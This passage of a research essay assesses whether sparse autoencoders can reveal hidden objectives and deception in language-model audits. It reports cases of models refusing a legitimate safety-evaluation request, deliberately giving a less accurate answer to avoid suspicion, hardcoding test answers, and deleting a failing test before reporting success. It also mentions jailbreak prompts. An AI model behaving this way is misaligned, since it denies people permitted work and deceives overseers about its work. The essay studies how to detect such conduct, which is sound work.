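*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, adversarial prompting and searches of the training data. This shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but other methods also uncovered the objective.

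Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, which they ran 16 times on each model with each tool. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

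SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models criticise proposals to regulate AI when a conversation turns to specific legislation. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight with the SAE, which showed active latents for AI governance and regulation. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

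We can't attribute the SAE's weak overall results to reconstruction error. On a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion. The tool also read activations from only 50 generic prompts, which may never trigger a behaviour that depends on context. It kept only tokens whose most active latents shared a theme, on the assumption that the others were noise. This makes the output easier to read, but it may discard badly reconstructed tokens, whose latents could be largely unrelated.

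Anthropic's system cards describe using SAEs on its own frontier models. While testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model refused a legitimate request to make safety evaluations more realistic. SAE latents for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the prompt. An activation oracle gave consistent results, and the model also called the request deceptive in its written reasoning.

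The investigators also suspected that one of the model's stated reasons, that the work would undermine safety evaluations, was a cover story. They found no latents for concealment or false excuses at that point, except those already active on the prompt, and took this as evidence against a cover story. This inference from absence depends on the dictionary having suitable latents and on those latents firing when a model makes a false excuse. If a deception latent was already active on the prompt, its activity during the reply could reflect either the model's own deception or its view of the request, which weakens the inference further.

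The Mythos Preview card describes a model that accidentally found the correct answers to a task and then hid this. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it wrote an answer that was accurate, but not so accurate that it would look suspicious. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions mentioned avoiding suspicion. In this case, too, the written reasoning already revealed much of the problem. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that a tool of this kind exposed thoughts about avoiding detection when the same model cheated on a training task.

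In another episode, a verbalizer seemed to detect the model's awareness of a grader, but SAEs did not. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. The SAE showed a latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that its SAEs may have been too small to learn one.

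This is a plausible but inconclusive example of a missing feature. The verbalizer might have inferred a grader from the prompt, which mentioned a reward for passing the tests. Its descriptions of nearby tokens also aren't independent, so the same mistake could recur across them.

Neither the AuditBench results nor the system cards' accounts of these episodes include the reconstruction error on the relevant transcripts, so we can't tell from the published audits whether SAEs succeed on low-error tokens and fail on high-error ones.

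### Can an audit conclude that a concept is absent?

Some researchers argue that unexplained error undermines any claim that a concept is absent. Let $v$ be the direction of the concept's feature, with length one, and suppose the reconstruction contains none of it. All of the feature must then be in the error vector, so the share of the activation's squared distance from the mean that it accounts for can't exceed the relative error:

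$$\frac{\big(v^{\mathsf T}(x_t-\bar{x})\big)^2}{\|x_t-\bar{x}\|_2^2} \le r_t .$$

At a relative error of 0.15, the SAE could have missed a feature that accounts for up to 15% of the squared distance. The error alone rules out a missed feature of 1% only if the relative error is below 0.01. The Qwen and Llama SAEs in the previous section leave about 0.3 of the variance in general text unexplained, so this argument applies to ordinary tokens as well as the tail. The missed feature could be much larger in the tail, where a relative error of 0.90 would allow it to account for up to 90% of the squared distance.

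Room for a feature isn't evidence that it is there, however. If an error of 0.15 were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 3.1 8B activation, each direction would hold less than 0.004% of the squared distance. Real errors aren't spread evenly, so the useful question is how much of the concept they contain. A probe can help to answer this. If $w$ holds the weights of a linear probe for the concept, its score splits into two parts:

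$$w^{\mathsf T}(x_t-\bar{x}) = w^{\mathsf T}(\hat{x}_t-\bar{x}) + w^{\mathsf T}(x_t-\hat{x}_t).$$

If most of the score on known examples comes from the last term, the SAE is failing to reconstruct what the probe detects, and a lack of relevant latents is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

If the encoder's mistakes are scattered, an audit may still succeed, because it needs only one informative latent at one token. Suppose a cover-up lasts 30 tokens and a relevant latent has a 10% chance of firing at each. If the chances were independent, it would fire at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. But if the dictionary has no suitable latent, the SAE misses the concept at all 30 tokens. The missing grader latent may be such a case, since the verbalizer pointed to a grader at many tokens.

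Probes and behavioural tests can find some of what SAEs miss. Google DeepMind's results support this for concepts with labelled examples, and the prompting tools in AuditBench often revealed behaviour that the SAE didn't. But an auditor has to know what to look for to use a probe, and a behavioural test works only if it triggers the behaviour. Success rates were also low on the hardest AuditBench models, averaging 22.2% across tools, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat.

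Others would use SAEs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to check them, a view that *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) takes in its title. In the AI regulation case, for example, the latents suggested a topic to the investigator, whose questions then exposed the bias. Missing features do less harm here, because the auditor loses some leads but doesn't gain false confidence. The cover-story analysis for Claude Opus 4.6 goes beyond this use because it treats missing activations as evidence.

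Low reconstruction error wouldn't by itself make evidence from labelled latents reliable, because the labels may be wrong. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025), a preliminary study, found that latents with automatic labels about deception rarely fired when models lied strategically in a game. In a separate insider-trading test, patterns across unlabelled latents distinguished deceptive responses from compliant ones. An auditor who searches by label can therefore miss useful information in the latents, even if the reconstruction is perfect.

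High reconstruction error is therefore a valid reason to doubt claims that a concept is absent, but it isn't enough to conclude that SAEs are useless in audits. Such claims can also be wrong at tokens with ordinary error, because a small missing feature or a misleading label can hide a concept there.

### High error as a signal for human review

An auditor could also flag tokens with high reconstruction error for inspection. This resembles out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. Recent work uses SAEs for that task, but relies mainly on the latent code rather than the error.

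Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train SAEs on several layers of image classifiers and then use only the encoders. They compare an image's code with the average code for its predicted class and treat low similarity as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, explicitly avoid reconstruction loss and instead look at how an image's activity is divided among the latents typical of its predicted class. Both methods need a set of known classes, and an auditor reading a chat transcript has no obvious equivalent.

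Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do use reconstruction error in language models, but combine it with the code in one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that latent fires in training. The second term is large when latents that rarely fire are strongly active. Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on simple stories without typos. The average score was 527.9 on such stories, 568.7 when half the words contained typos, and 600.4 on Shakespeare.

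Suresh and colleagues report that reconstruction error was higher on Shakespeare, but the combined scores don't show how much the error contributed. As the formula is written, error adds about 1 for a typical token, so nearly all of the 527.9 would come from the latents. If $s$ were instead the error per entry of the activation, the model's 512 entries would add about 512, and error would make up most of the score. An auditor who wants to use error as a signal needs the two terms reported separately.

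The same paper studies prompts that trick Llama 3.1 8B into answering requests it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues picked the 100 latents most correlated with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active at the end of successful prompts and 5.3 at the end of unsuccessful ones. Part of this gap follows from how they chose the latents, but successful prompts also activated more latents in total. The comparison doesn't use reconstruction error, but it suggests that an unusual input may activate more latents when their number can vary, and so may show up less in the error.

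Even a good signal would produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose an auditor flags the 0.1% of tokens with the highest error in a sample of ten million, which gives 10,000 flags. If ten of them are the behaviour the auditor is looking for, only 0.1% of the flags are useful. At one minute per flag, reading them all would take about 167 hours, and a reviewer reading in random order would go through about 900 before reaching the first useful one.

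This example makes optimistic assumptions about the signal. If the sample contains only ten such tokens and error is unrelated to the behaviour, the expected number among the flagged tokens is 0.01. Finding all ten would mean that flagged tokens are 1,000 times as likely as the average token to show the behaviour, but 99.9% of the flags would still be false alarms.

The image detectors would face the same problem. Karmacharya and colleagues measure performance at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. On one of their two classifiers, the detector wrongly accepts an average of 26.4% of unfamiliar images at that threshold. A detector with the same error rates on the ten million tokens would catch about seven of the ten and raise 500,000 false alarms.

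Auditors can reduce the work by reviewing documents instead of tokens, since one strange document may produce hundreds of flags. They can set a separate threshold for each kind of text, so that languages the SAE handles badly don't fill the list. They can also filter the flags with a language model that reads the surrounding text. If the model kept nine of the ten useful flags and 1% of the others, about 109 flags would remain, and about 8% of them would be useful. But a filter that reads only text would tend to discard cases where the behaviour shows only in the activations.

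For now, high error is more useful as a warning about the latents. An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion from the latents at a particular token has good reason to check with another tool if the relative error there is 0.90, however rare the behaviour is.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should compare error on the audited transcripts with error on ordinary text, using the same SAE, mean activation and exclusions. A simple measure is the share of transcript tokens whose error exceeds the 99% quantile for ordinary text. If that share is close to 1%, the transcripts are no harder to reconstruct than usual by this measure, but if it is 8%, the latents are less trustworthy. When a conclusion depends on a short passage, such as the moment a model deletes a file, the report should list the error at each token in that passage.

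The auditor should also report how well the method detects known examples of the behaviour. They should choose the latents on one set of examples, test them on another, and record how often they fire on similar text without the behaviour. Even if the latents detect all 30 independent examples in a small test, the true miss rate could be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. The examples should also come from models that acquired the behaviour in different ways. On the easiest AuditBench models, average success across tools was 51.3%, more than twice the rate on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that arises on its own.

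The detection rate determines how much a null result is worth. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a transcript contains a cover-up, and the latents raise a false alarm on 5% of honest transcripts. If they detect 90% of cover-ups, a null result lowers the suspicion to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 1.2\%.$$

If they detect only 30%, it falls to 7.6%. A detection rate from known examples may also be too high for transcripts with much larger error, so the report needs both figures.

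The table gives suggested wording for a null result. The numbers in it are invented. The wording in each row applies only if the auditor has also made the checks in the rows above it.

| What the auditor checked | What the report can say |
|---|---|
| Latents with labels about concealment | "We found no active latents with these labels." |
| The same latents on known examples | "Latents that detected 27 of 30 known cover-ups were inactive in these transcripts." |
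| Reconstruction error | "Error was similar to that on the known examples, so it gives no reason to expect a lower detection rate." |
| Probes and behavioural tests | "Other methods that detect known cover-ups also found none here." |

None of these results supports the claim that the model has no tendency to conceal things. Even if the methods detected every cover-up, finding none in 3,000 independent transcripts would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a cover-up in one in 1,000 similar transcripts.
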